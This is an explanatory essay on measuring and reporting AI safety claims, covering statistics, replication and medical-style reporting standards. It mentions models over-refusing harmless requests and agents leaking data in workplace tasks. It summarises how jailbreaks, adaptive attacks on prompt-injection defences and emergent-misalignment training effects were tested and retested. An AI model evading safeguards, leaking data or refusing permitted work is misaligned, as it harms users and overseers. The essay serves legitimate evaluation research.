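| General guidance and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

In OpenAI's example, a user asked for the electrical specifications needed to set off fireworks from a distance. The older model o3 provided them, but refused when the user worded the request more suspiciously. GPT-5 withheld the specifications, pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. Its response opened with "Sorry", so keyword matching would count it as a refusal, although a professional could find it useful.

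A single refusal rate can't describe such responses, so Yuan and colleagues graded safety and helpfulness separately. They took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and generated four responses to each. An automated grader labelled every response safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 (no value, such as a flat refusal) to 4 (a full answer). They reported results separately for benign prompts, malicious prompts and "dual-use" prompts, whose purpose is unclear.

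In an experiment that changed only the type of safety training, the new method made responses to dual-use prompts safer and kept safety similar on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than one point on malicious ones. Only safe responses received a helpfulness rating, so the gain on malicious prompts doesn't mean that the model helped with more crimes. Under the rubric, a refusal that offers concrete, appropriate alternatives can score 3.

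Rating the helpfulness of only the safe responses can distort a comparison between models. Suppose an old model gives 80 safe responses with an average rating of 3.5, and 20 unsafe ones. A new model gives the same 80 safe responses and replaces the unsafe ones with safe but limited answers, each rated 2. Its average falls to 3.2, although no safe response got worse. To avoid this, a developer can publish the share of all responses that were unsafe and the share that received each helpfulness rating.

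The results also depend on who judges each prompt's intent. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this judgement is subjective, and give "exploit this buffer overflow" (a request to take advantage of a common software flaw) as an example. Their classifier sometimes labels arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. A flat refusal of a legitimate security researcher could then appear among the responses to malicious prompts, where few readers would recognise it as a failure to help.

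## Chance, selective reporting and what repeated tests find

The final version of Anthropic's classifiers let through 74% fewer serious jailbreaks per attempt than the previous generation, which let through 1.9 per 100,000 attempts. But the final version's rate is based on a single successful jailbreak, and a second would have lowered the reduction to 47%.

A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty due to chance as a range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. The usual 95% method produces intervals that contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For one success in 198,000 independent attempts, the interval runs from about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000. From this count alone, the final version could be far better than its predecessor or slightly worse.

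### Rates near zero

The textbook interval for a rate, measured on n requests, is:

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

This fails when the rate is close to zero. If a model gives no harmful responses to 100 requests, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as though 100 requests had proved the model perfect. A better approach is to find how high the true rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If each response is harmful with probability p, the chance of seeing none in 100 is (1 − p)^100. Setting this to 5% gives:

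p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%

Under the rule of three, a model with no failures in n independent requests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n. That limit is about 3% after 100 requests and 0.3% after 1,000. A developer who wants to claim fewer than one harmful response per 10,000 requests needs about 30,000 requests without a failure.

When there are a few failures, the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals work better than the textbook one. These are the Wilson intervals for the fictional team's two versions, with 500 requests each:

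| | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 12% | 9.4% to 15.1% |
| New version | 2.4% | 1.4% to 4.1% |
| Relative reduction | 80% | 63% to 89% |

The interval for the reduction treats the two runs as separate samples. The improvement is real, but "80%" is more precise than the data.

Common safety datasets contain only 100–500 harmful prompts, and researchers often use just part of one, according to *Position*, a critique of safety testing by Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026). If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

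### An 80% reduction that could be nothing

Suppose a smaller team sends the same 100 requests to both versions of its model. The old version gives five harmful responses. The new version gives one, to a request that the old version also answered harmfully. The team announces "80% fewer harmful responses".

The two versions gave different results on only four requests. If the training did nothing, each of those four was equally likely to favour either version, and the probability that all four would favour the same one, as they did here, is 2 × (1/2)^4, or 12.5%. To get below the conventional 5% threshold, the team would need at least six such requests, all favouring the same version.

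A paired comparison matches the versions request by request, and can be much more sensitive than comparing totals. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. They estimated from a chart that o1 had answered 232 and Sonnet 222. They treated these as separate samples and got a p-value of 0.12, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear 12% of the time if the models were equally good.

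But both models answered the same prompts. The totals imply that o1 failed on 18 and Sonnet on 28. If Sonnet failed on all 18 of the prompts that o1 did, plus ten more, the p-value is 0.002. If the models had no failures in common, 28 prompts were failed only by Sonnet and 18 only by o1, and the p-value is about 0.18. Readers can't tell which applies unless the researchers publish how many prompts each model failed alone.

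On harmful prompts, o1's lead was statistically significant with an automated judge (274 of 313 against 247). With human labels, the lead shrank to 92% against 90%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Beyer and colleagues still consider the original conclusion sound because OpenAI also had results from larger internal datasets.

### Requests that resemble each other

All these calculations assume that each request provides new information. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, ask for bomb-making instructions. A model that refuses one will probably refuse most of the others. Sending the same request many times creates a similar problem.

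If a test set contains groups of m related requests, a rough effective sample size is:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how alike the results are within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose 100 requests consist of ten rewordings of each of ten questions. If ρ = 0.5, they provide about as much information as 18 independent requests. If the test finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 15%, compared with 3% if all 100 requests were independent. If ρ = 1, it could be 26%.

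### Another training run

Training involves random choices too, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small open models on harmless questions and answers, repeating each run with five seeds. They sent every resulting model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

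A developer who happened to compare those two copies could announce an 11% reduction without having changed the training method. More test requests would measure each copy more precisely but wouldn't show which one was typical. Supporting a claim about a training method therefore takes several training runs, though one is enough for a claim about a finished model, since that is the only copy users will use.

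Despite the noise, Fraser and colleagues' main result held for every seed. Training on either dataset made both models substantially more likely to comply with unsafe requests.

### Trying many things and showing the best

Chance is more likely to produce a misleading headline number when researchers can choose which result to publish. If a useless intervention has a 5% chance of appearing to work in any one test, the chance that it appears to work in at least one of 20 independent tests is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A team with five benchmarks and four judges has 20 results to choose from. Those results would not be independent, so the figure would be lower than 64%, but still well above 5%.

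Choosing among checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at different stages of training, has the same effect. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 5%, and a team tests each on 200 different requests. On average, the best will show a rate of 2.8%, an apparent reduction of 44%. Choosing the best checkpoint is sensible, but its published rate should be measured on new requests.

Selection can also make a danger look larger. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the study that discovered this effect featured eight questions its researchers had chosen afterwards for their interesting answers. The misalignment rate was 20% on those questions and 6% on 48 questions registered in advance, so the effect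 was real on both sets but more than three times as large on the selected one.

Readers can rarely tell how selective a study was. Beyer and colleagues cite studies that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts from larger sets, and note that researchers often describe their selection criteria poorly or not at all. A defence paper can also omit the attacks that succeeded.

Reporting uncertainty would at least expose the weakest results, but most benchmark papers don't report it. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers benchmarks of all kinds, with about 8% on alignment, and leaves out those that companies released without peer review, so it doesn't give a rate for safety claims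 in particular. Most papers also had only one main reviewer, and agreement on the 46 that two people reviewed was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect).

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge practical reasons for the shortcuts. One common attack runs the target model 256,000 times for each request, so a university group may not be able to afford to test a full dataset. Small tests let researchers try out ideas quickly, and 50 requests are enough when an attack nearly always succeeds. Automated judges make mistakes, but nobody could label millions of responses by hand. Machine learning has also advanced for years while using flawed metrics.

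These are good arguments for small exploratory tests, but weaker ones for headline results. Beyer and colleagues point out that small tests save less than they appear to, because later researchers have to rerun every earlier method on their own selection of prompts. They suggest that each dataset come with a small fixed subset for development, and that researchers use the full set for their main claims.

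### Three ways to repeat a test

Repeating a study can mean several things:

- **Rerunning the same code** on the same requests can uncover mistakes in the software and shows how much the result varies by chance.
- **Repeating with new data**, such as other requests, models or training runs, shows whether the result extends beyond the original cases.
- **Testing harder**, for instance with attackers who adapt to a defence, shows whether it withstands more than the original test demanded.

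A defence can pass the first two and fail the third. If a repeated test gives a different result, the original number may have been wrong, it may have been correct but only for a narrower claim than people took from it, or the model may have changed.

Independent repeats seem to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a 2026 paper, describes a pilot review of ten alignment papers. None of the ten cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. Even if the sample were random, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 26%, and only one person classified the papers.

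Souly and colleagues, Schreiber and Goldstein, and three other groups have retested some prominent safety claims. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, first released in 2025, attacked 12 published defences. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, audited six defences that act on the user's input. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, retested three ways of preventing emergent misalignment.

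| Subject | Original result | Later result | Retested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic | 43% success against GPT-4 | Mostly vacuous or incoherent answers | Souly and colleagues |
| Meta SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection | 2% attack success | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks | Under 1% attack success | 15.2%, compared with 13.3% undefended | Pratap and colleagues |
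| Mixing harmless examples into bad training data | Less emergent misalignment | Confirmed on standard questions, but not on prompts resembling the bad data | Dubiński and colleagues |
| Emergent misalignment from insecure code | Found in GPT-4o | Confirmed in GPT-4o, consistent in 2 of 12 open models | Schreiber and Goldstein |

### A jailbreak that produced little of use

Of these figures, the Scots Gaelic one comes closest to being wrong. It came from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, which reported 79% success for its translation attack overall. The paper included a shortened response that appeared to show GPT-4 giving dangerous instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result and read the full responses, they found no actionable information. They had similar results with several other jailbreaks.

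The model's safety training had still failed in one sense, because it engaged with requests it should have declined. But the suggestion that an attacker would get useful help did not replicate. Souly and colleagues didn't publish a corrected rate for Scots Gaelic, so their result doesn't show how far off the 43% was. In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues found the same gap between keyword matching and a judge that looked for useful content, this time on smaller models.

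### Defences against stronger and different attacks

Researchers learned to distrust fixed attacks long before chatbots. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, called success against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient", because existing attacks were designed for existing defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke 13 published defences for machine learning models, whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks, but not strong enough ones.

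Nasr and colleagues found much the same with language models. The original papers reported attack success near zero for most of the 12 defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against one filter, PIGuard, they succeeded 71% of the time. On a selected group of tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded every time.

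Meta SecAlign's 2% was the correct rate for a fixed set of attacks, but it was little guide to how often an attacker who could keep adjusting would succeed. The jump from 2% to 96% can't be attributed to adaptation alone, because the attackers also used considerable resources and a search gets many more attempts than a fixed test. In the tests of filters, the automated attack also received the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker may never see. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

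The August 2026 audit by Pratap and colleagues used attacks that were not adapted to the defences. It tested six open models with 100 jailbreak prompts in ordinary language, such as role-play scenarios. The developers of the defences had mostly tested them on automated attacks, some of which add strings of odd characters that are easy to disrupt or detect. With five of the defences, average attack success was between 10.7% and 16.0%, compared with 13.3% with no defence. None of those differences is large enough to rule out chance. The sixth defence, which monitors whole conversations, flagged only 12% of successful jailbreaks.

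The evidence is weaker for the audit's most striking claim, that defences sometimes make models less safe. Attack success was higher with the defence than without it in 11 of 30 combinations of model and defence. But four of the six models had refused every request without any defence, so their results could only stay the same or get worse. Those four models account for seven of the 11 increases. In the ten combinations where a defence could have helped, attack success fell in six and rose in four.

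One of the defences, a filter for unnatural text, never flagged anything. Yet with this filter in place, measured attack success fell from 24% to 11% on one model and rose from 0% to 5% on another. Since the filter did nothing, random variation or some difference in the set-up must have caused these changes, and the same could be true of other changes in the audit. The audit's averages are good evidence that these defences do little against ordinary-language jailbreaks, but they don't refute the original results on other attacks.

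### Training interventions that partly held up

Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples into the bad training data, training on harmless examples afterwards, and "inoculation prompting". Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested or acceptable, so that the model is less likely to adopt it elsewhere.

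All three worked on the standard questions. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. But when the researchers asked for answers in a format resembling the code in the training data, the rate was 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, it was still 22.3%.

The other remedies had mixed results. After 10,000 harmless examples, misaligned answers in the code-like format fell to 0.41%, about ten times the rate on standard questions but still rare. One test of inoculation prompting used training data that leads a model to adopt Hitler's persona. Without inoculation, models claimed to be Hitler in 31% of responses. Inoculated models almost never did, but repeating the inoculating instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. A harmless instruction with similar wording had no effect in some training runs and produced the claim 90%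 of the time in others, so a single run could have suggested either no effect or a strong one.

A developer could therefore correctly report that each remedy reduces misalignment on standard tests, but not that it eliminates misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues think the remedies may still be worth using, because they also lower the rate of misalignment when a trigger is present. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a less encouraging study from outside emergent misalignment, in which inoculation made two of six models more willing to misbehave when users explicitly asked them to.

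Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the original experiment on emergent misalignment. The effect held in GPT-4o, where misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on their broader test. Of the 12 open models, two showed the effect with both seeds and three with only one. A study with a single seed could have found or missed the effect in those three models, depending on the seed.

They also propose stopping training early as a remedy. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, they found a checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the coding task without significant misalignment. This standard is generous, because a smaller test would detect less misalignment and later checkpoints would pass it. When the researchers tried adversarial prompts, one early-stopped model behaved about as well as a model trained on secure code, but another behaved about as badly as the fully trained version.

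### When the model or the repeat has changed

A hosted model can also change between the original test and the repeat. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded on 44–50% of requests to GPT-3.5, depending on where the requests came from. After the researchers published the attack prompts, its success rate against GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. Both numbers could be correct, but the drop may reflect a fix for those particular prompts. If so, newly generated prompts could work better.

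A repeated test can also fail to match the published result because its set-up is different. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one open model under several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose, varying details such as the formatting template and the numerical precision. Attack success ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt and was 47% without one. A researcher who got 47% where a paper had reported 85% might conclude that the paper had exaggerated, when only the set-up differed. It is safer to reproduce the published number under the original conditions first, and then change one thing at a time.

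## Reporting standards in medicine and machine learning

Researchers can reproduce a published number under its original conditions only if the report describes them. Medical researchers have spent three decades working out what a trial report has to contain. Their main standard is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), first published in 1996. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), is a 30-item checklist for randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment.

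Many of the items respond to a known way in which trial reports have misled readers:

| Failure | What authors must now report | Item |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable trials stay unpublished | Registry, number and date of registration | 2 |
| Authors swap outcomes after the trial starts | Prespecified outcomes, and any changes with reasons | 14, 10 |
| Patients disappear from the analysis | Numbers assigned, treated and analysed, with losses and exclusions by group | 22a, 22b |
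| Relative effects alone look too large | Both absolute and relative effects for yes-or-no outcomes | 26 |
| Significance tests stand in for results | A result for each group, and the effect with its precision | 26 |
| Reports leave out side effects | How the researchers assessed harms, and all harms in each group | 15, 27 |

A companion paper, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, gives evidence of these failures. In one comparison of 102 trials with their protocols, 62% of the reports had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome, the main result a trial is designed to measure. In another comparison, of 48 Canadian trials, 40% of the reports had done so. None of the 150 reports mentioned any such change.

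Item 14 makes such switches harder to hide because authors must define outcomes completely. They have to give the measurement, how they analyse it for each patient, how they combine results across patients, and when they measure, so "blood pressure" alone isn't enough. "Attack success" is also incomplete. A full definition might be "the share of 200 attack goals for which our judge labels at least one of ten responses harmful, tested on the release version".

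Authors may still change their plans. In one trial, fewer patients were dying than the researchers had predicted, so they added hospital admissions to the main outcome. They decided this after a masked analysis, in which nobody could see which treatment was doing better, and explained the change in their report. Item 10 is meant to let readers distinguish such a change from one made after seeing which treatment did better.

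Item 22 covers exclusions. Patients may drop out because the treatment made them ill, so analyzing only those who remain can make the drug look better than it is. The fictional team with 100 blank responses has the same problem. Its equivalent of CONSORT's flow diagram would be one line per version, starting with "500 requests sent, 400 answered, 100 blank".

A good example of item 26 fits in one table row. In a trial of early treatment for newborns, 429 of 1,344 (31.9%) died or still needed oxygen at their expected date of birth, against 514 of 1,346 (38.2%) with delayed treatment. The risk ratio was 0.84 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93) and the absolute difference was 6.3 percentage points (2.7 to 9.9). Both intervals are for the comparison between the groups. Reports often make the mistake of giving only a separate interval for each group, which leaves readers to guess how certain the improvement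 is.

### Harms, funders and estimands

CONSORT's 2001 checklist had a single item on harms. *Reporting of harms data in RCTs* explains that an extension followed in 2004 because trial reports kept describing benefits much better than harms. Researchers updated the extension in 2022, and the 2025 checklist incorporates parts of it. Authors must now state objectives for harms as well as benefits (item 7), and the guidance for abstracts includes important harms. The companion paper discourages authors from leaving out harms that fall below a set threshold. Researchers who reanalysed patient data from six trials of the drug gabapentin found important harms that the published reports had not disclosed.

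The same paper recommends the word "harms" over "safety" for unwanted effects. But in AI, "safety" is usually the benefit a developer claims, and the harms of the intervention are refused questions, worse answers and slower responses. A developer following items 15 and 27 would say how it looked for each of these harms and report the result even if it found none.

Item 5a covers funders, which matters because AI developers often design, run and report the tests of their own models. In medicine, industry-funded studies reach favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as others. In trials at high risk of funder influence, estimated effects were 12% larger on average. Neither figure applies to AI, but there is no obvious reason why AI developers would be less tempted than drug companies to favour their own products.

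Two analysts can get different answers from the same drug trial because one counts patients who stopped taking the drug and the other doesn't. Drug regulators addressed this problem in ICH E9(R1), a 2019 addendum to their international guideline on trial statistics. Under the addendum, researchers first define the estimand by specifying the treatments, the patients, the outcome, the summary measure, and how they will handle "intercurrent events". These are events after treatment begins that affect the outcome or its meaning, such as a patient switching to another medicine.

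AI systems have intercurrent events too, such as the handovers in Anthropic's prompt injection test, when safety classifiers passed some of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model. Under what the addendum calls a treatment policy strategy, the handover is part of the system, so every run counts. Under a hypothetical strategy, the aim is to estimate how Fable 5.1 would have done with no handovers. Its results on the runs it kept don't show this, because the classifiers selected which runs to pass on, and those may have contained the more dangerous attacks. Anthropic would have to run the test again with the handovers turned off, an easy step with a model that medical trials can't take with a patient.

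CONSORT also has an extension for trials of AI tools in healthcare, set out in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020). Its numbering follows the 2010 checklist. Researchers should report which version of the algorithm they used (item 5(i)), how they handled poor or missing input data (5(iii)), what they found when they analysed the algorithm's errors (19) and whether others can access it (25). A chatbot developer could report all four, although the extension concerns patient care and does not cover tests on collections of prompts.

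### Whether the standards work

Hopewell and colleagues cite the largest body of evidence, a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely than journals that didn't. This is encouraging, but endorsing journals may also attract more careful authors or have stricter editors, and Hopewell and colleagues say that a causal effect "cannot be proven".

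Journals can also endorse a reporting standard without enforcing it. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trial reports with the trials' registered plans. The reports came from five leading medical journals, all of which endorsed CONSORT. In 58 of them (87%), the team found discrepancies serious enough for a correction letter. The reports contained an average of about five new outcomes each that the authors had not declared as new.

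Registration at least made the checking possible. In 2004 an international committee of medical editors announced that its journals would consider only trials registered before the first patient enrolled, and registrations rose substantially. Registration may also affect results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart trials funded by the US government. Of those published before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their outcomes in advance. But ordinary care also improved over the period, which would have made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit.

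Checklists have had less success with spin, wording that distorts a trial's results. Boutron and colleagues (2010) read 72 reports of trials that had found no significant effect on their primary outcome. In 58% of them, the abstract's conclusions contained spin, for instance by stressing a favourable secondary result. In a later experiment with 300 clinicians, those who read abstracts with spin rated the treatment's benefit at 3.6 out of 10, against 2.9 for those who read versions without it. An abstract can mislead in this way even when all its facts are correct, so a checklist of facts won't catch spin. Item 29 requires authors to interpret their results consistently with the data, but an editor has to judge whether they did.

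Harms are still poorly reported, too. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* checked 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery against the 2022 harms checklist. Only 14 (24%) adequately defined their outcomes for both benefits and harms (item 6a). *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* found that eight trials followed a median of 50% of the recommendations for reporting harms. Most of these trials were published before the 2022 checklist, so they are better evidence that poor reporting has persisted than that the checklist failed to fix it.

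*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 trials published after the CONSORT-AI reporting standard. The trials met a median of 90% of the standard, yet only ten reported using it, and only 3 of the 52 journals endorsed or required it. Authors consistently under-reported some details, including the algorithm's version, without which nobody can repeat a test on the same model.

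The evidence favours reporting standards, but mostly because they give outsiders something to check a report against. A trial can satisfy every item on the CONSORT checklist and still be poor, and Hopewell and colleagues warn against using the checklist to grade quality.

### Standards for machine learning

The best-known checklist in machine learning belongs to NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Authors answer each question with yes, no or "not applicable" and a short justification. They may answer no and still have their paper accepted. REFORMS, a checklist that 19 researchers published in 2024, has 32 items for scientists who use machine learning to study other subjects, such as disease or civil war. The researchers were especially worried about leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training.

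*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is the closest of these to the safety claims in system cards. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Reviewers give a developer's report 1 point for each criterion it fully satisfies, 0.5 for each it partly satisfies and 0 for the rest.

| | Denominators | Judges | Uncertainty | Costs of a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
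| NeurIPS checklist | Data splits and test details | Instructions and pay for human labellers, but not the accuracy of an AI judge | Error bars, and which variation they capture | Computing used, but not over-refusal |
| REFORMS | Where the data came from, sample size, missing data | Definition of the outcome, but nothing specific to AI judges | An estimate for each measure, and how the authors calculated it | No specific item |
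| STREAM | Number and type of test items | Who or what graded, and any comparison with other graders | Uncertainty and number of runs | Outside its scope |

The NeurIPS checklist has an unusual provision relevant to selective reporting. Authors should disclose whether the whole project, including preliminary and failed experiments, used more computing than the experiments in the paper. Readers then know whether there were unreported experiments, but not their results.

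STREAM is the strictest of the three on graders. It doesn't require an over-refusal rate because it covers tests of dangerous knowledge, which measure what a model can do and can be interpreted without one. Someone who applied STREAM to "80% fewer harmful responses" would get the number of requests, the grader and the interval, but could miss that the new model refuses half of all chemistry homework questions.

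Official guidance has similar gaps. NIST's statistical report covers uncertainty well, and the government institutes' best-practice guide covers rubrics carefully. But both mainly address tests of ability, so a developer claiming that an update made its model safer would have to adapt them.

### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Critics argued in 2025 that AI companies' evaluation reports mostly didn't support the companies' claims. A company would publish a model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities and conclude that the model was below some threshold, without explaining what scores would have put it above. A score could also depend on how many attempts the model was allowed. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, and later recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing several attempts.

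That was a fair description of many reports at the time. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from that spring with STREAM and looked for places where better reporting would noticeably help readers. The developers had written all three before STREAM existed, so any gaps show how far practice had to improve, not that anyone ignored the standard.

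OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is considerably better, though unevenly so.

OpenAI reports two prompt injection results with different denominators. In its own automated test, the average share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so the share that succeeded fell by 94%. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, with 1,810 selected attacks and 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a reduction of 69%. OpenAI could have used either reduction as its headline number. A company whose AI agents read email from strangers should pay more attention to the Gray Swan result, because 8.5% is still a lot if an attacker can try 15 times.

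Half of the prompts in one fixed jailbreak set came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to create training data, which reduces the overlap between training and testing. For multi-turn jailbreaks, OpenAI explains what it counts as harmful assistance but not how often its scores are wrong.

The card is more informative about a bias in HealthBench, the test with physicians' rubrics. Long answers have more chances to satisfy a rubric, so OpenAI deducts points for answers above 2,000 characters and adds some for shorter ones. It prints the score both ways:

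| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

The deduction reverses the order of the two models. It was already in use in other recent cards, which makes it less likely that OpenAI chose it to favour the new model. Readers who dislike it can use the raw scores.

**Uncertainty.** OpenAI gives 95% intervals for the fixed jailbreak prompts. It gives none in its table of unintended outcomes when models operate workplace software, such as sending data to the wrong person:

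| Share of tasks with a misaligned outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
| With the policy, as users get it by default | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |

The confirmation policy tells the model when to stop and get the user's approval. Without knowing how many tasks were run, readers can't tell whether Astra's fall from 3.4% to 3.0% is more than chance. Its rate of leaking data rose slightly, from 4.3% to 4.5%.

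The card has a chart that plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and Astra improves on both. The chart serves the purpose of CONSORT's harms items, which is to report harms alongside benefits. The table of workplace outcomes has no equivalent, since it leaves out how often a confirmation policy interrupts people, which is the main drawback of such a policy.

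OpenAI also keeps a dated change log, which partly meets item 10. On September 22 it corrected Astra's health scores after finding a mistake in the test's configuration. OpenAI took more care over estimands in two earlier cards. In the July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, it replaced single scores with curves showing how results change with the amount of reasoning. In an August update, it tested safety at the lowest reasoning settings, because most use happens there, and ability at the highest, to find the upper limit. Both choices are sensible, and readers know why OpenAI made them.

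The 2025 criticism is therefore partly out of date. One of its main targets was unexplained conclusions that a model was below a danger threshold. That doesn't apply to Astra's hacking ability, which OpenAI classes at the highest level in its own framework. But OpenAI still chose most of the tests, and there is still no outside body that requires it to report the ones it abandoned.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

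Several medical reporting rules apply to machine learning almost unchanged because they don't depend on the subject being a patient. A developer can name its main outcome before testing, account for every request, give both the absolute and relative reductions with an interval, report over-refusal beside the benefit, and explain what it changed. Blinding (item 20a) also applies, at least to the people or models that judge the responses.

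Random allocation is less important for testing models than in medical trials. Trials need it because a patient usually can't take both treatments under identical conditions, whereas a tester can send the same request to both versions of a model, so each request serves as its own control. Randomisation still matters in live experiments, where some users get the new version and others the old one.

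The remaining differences require more thought.

**Models change faster than drugs.** A pill approved this year will be chemically the same in ten years. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, another for Luna on October 29, and an addendum for a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra. All came within about two months of the Astra card. A trial report gives the dates of recruitment and follow-up (item 23a). A safety report should give the exact model version and the test date, and the developer should repeat the main test when it changes the model, because even an accurate result soon describes a version that is no longer available.

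AI tests are easier to repeat than drug trials, which is mostly an advantage. Drug researchers must often rely on one trial, while an AI developer can rerun the comparator, try several judges and train with more than one seed. Reporting standards for AI can reasonably require more than CONSORT does on all three.

But registration is less effective when tests are easy to run. It is hard to run a secret trial with 2,000 patients and then register it as new, but a developer could test a model privately on Monday and register the best outcome on Tuesday, so the registration date would prove little. It would be better for an outside body to hold the test requests and log every run, so that the developer gets one official result and readers can see how many attempts came before it. Smaller teams could at least publish the number of runs and checkpoints they tried.

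Attackers can study a new defence and look for ways around it. Diseases don't study drugs in this way, although bacteria do evolve resistance. If a developer fixes its attack prompts in advance, as a drug researcher fixes the dose, it will measure resistance to attacks that may already be out of date. It should instead fix how many attempts attackers get, how much computing power and human expert time they can use, and what information they have about the defence.

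Adaptive trials in medicine are a partial precedent, because researchers may change the sample size or drop a treatment midway under rules set beforehand. The companion paper to CONSORT requires researchers to separate these planned changes from unplanned ones. A red team could likewise write down in advance when it will change tactics and when it will stop. The stopping rule matters most to a reader, because a team that stops as soon as its attacks begin to work will make any defence look strong.

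**Published test items can leak into training.** Under item 4, trial authors explain how others can get the data. Sharing patients' blood pressure readings can't make the drug work better, but publishing 500 harmful requests can raise the next model's score without making it better at handling new requests. This can happen if the model's developer trains it on the published requests or on websites that copied them.

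Keeping everything secret isn't a good answer either, because outsiders then can't check the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues had to read the requests to show that some labeled "harmful" were harmless. A developer can publish a random sample of requests and responses, let independent researchers inspect the rest under an agreement, and write new requests for the next release. It has a second reason to restrict access to requests about weapons, but it can still publish the number of requests in each category and the full counts, since those don't help a model pass the test or an attacker build a weapon.

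## Writing an honest result: one report worked through

The fictional team claimed, "Our method cuts harmful responses by 80%." It could have turned this claim into a result readers can trust by writing a one-page plan, running two more tests and adding a second judge. The work might go as follows, with all figures invented.

### Decisions before the run

The team starts by writing down its choices:

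| Decision | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | Our extra training makes harmful responses to direct harmful requests rarer |
| Comparator | The same model before the training, with the same system prompt and settings |
| Requests | 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones on the same subjects, all new to the model |
| Attempts | One and ten per harmful request, one per harmless request |
| Judges | The AI judge from training, then one from another company with its own rubric; neither sees which version wrote a response |
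| Main outcome | The fall, in percentage points, in the share of harmful requests that get a harmful response in one attempt |
| Acceptable cost | Refusals of harmless requests rise by no more than three points |

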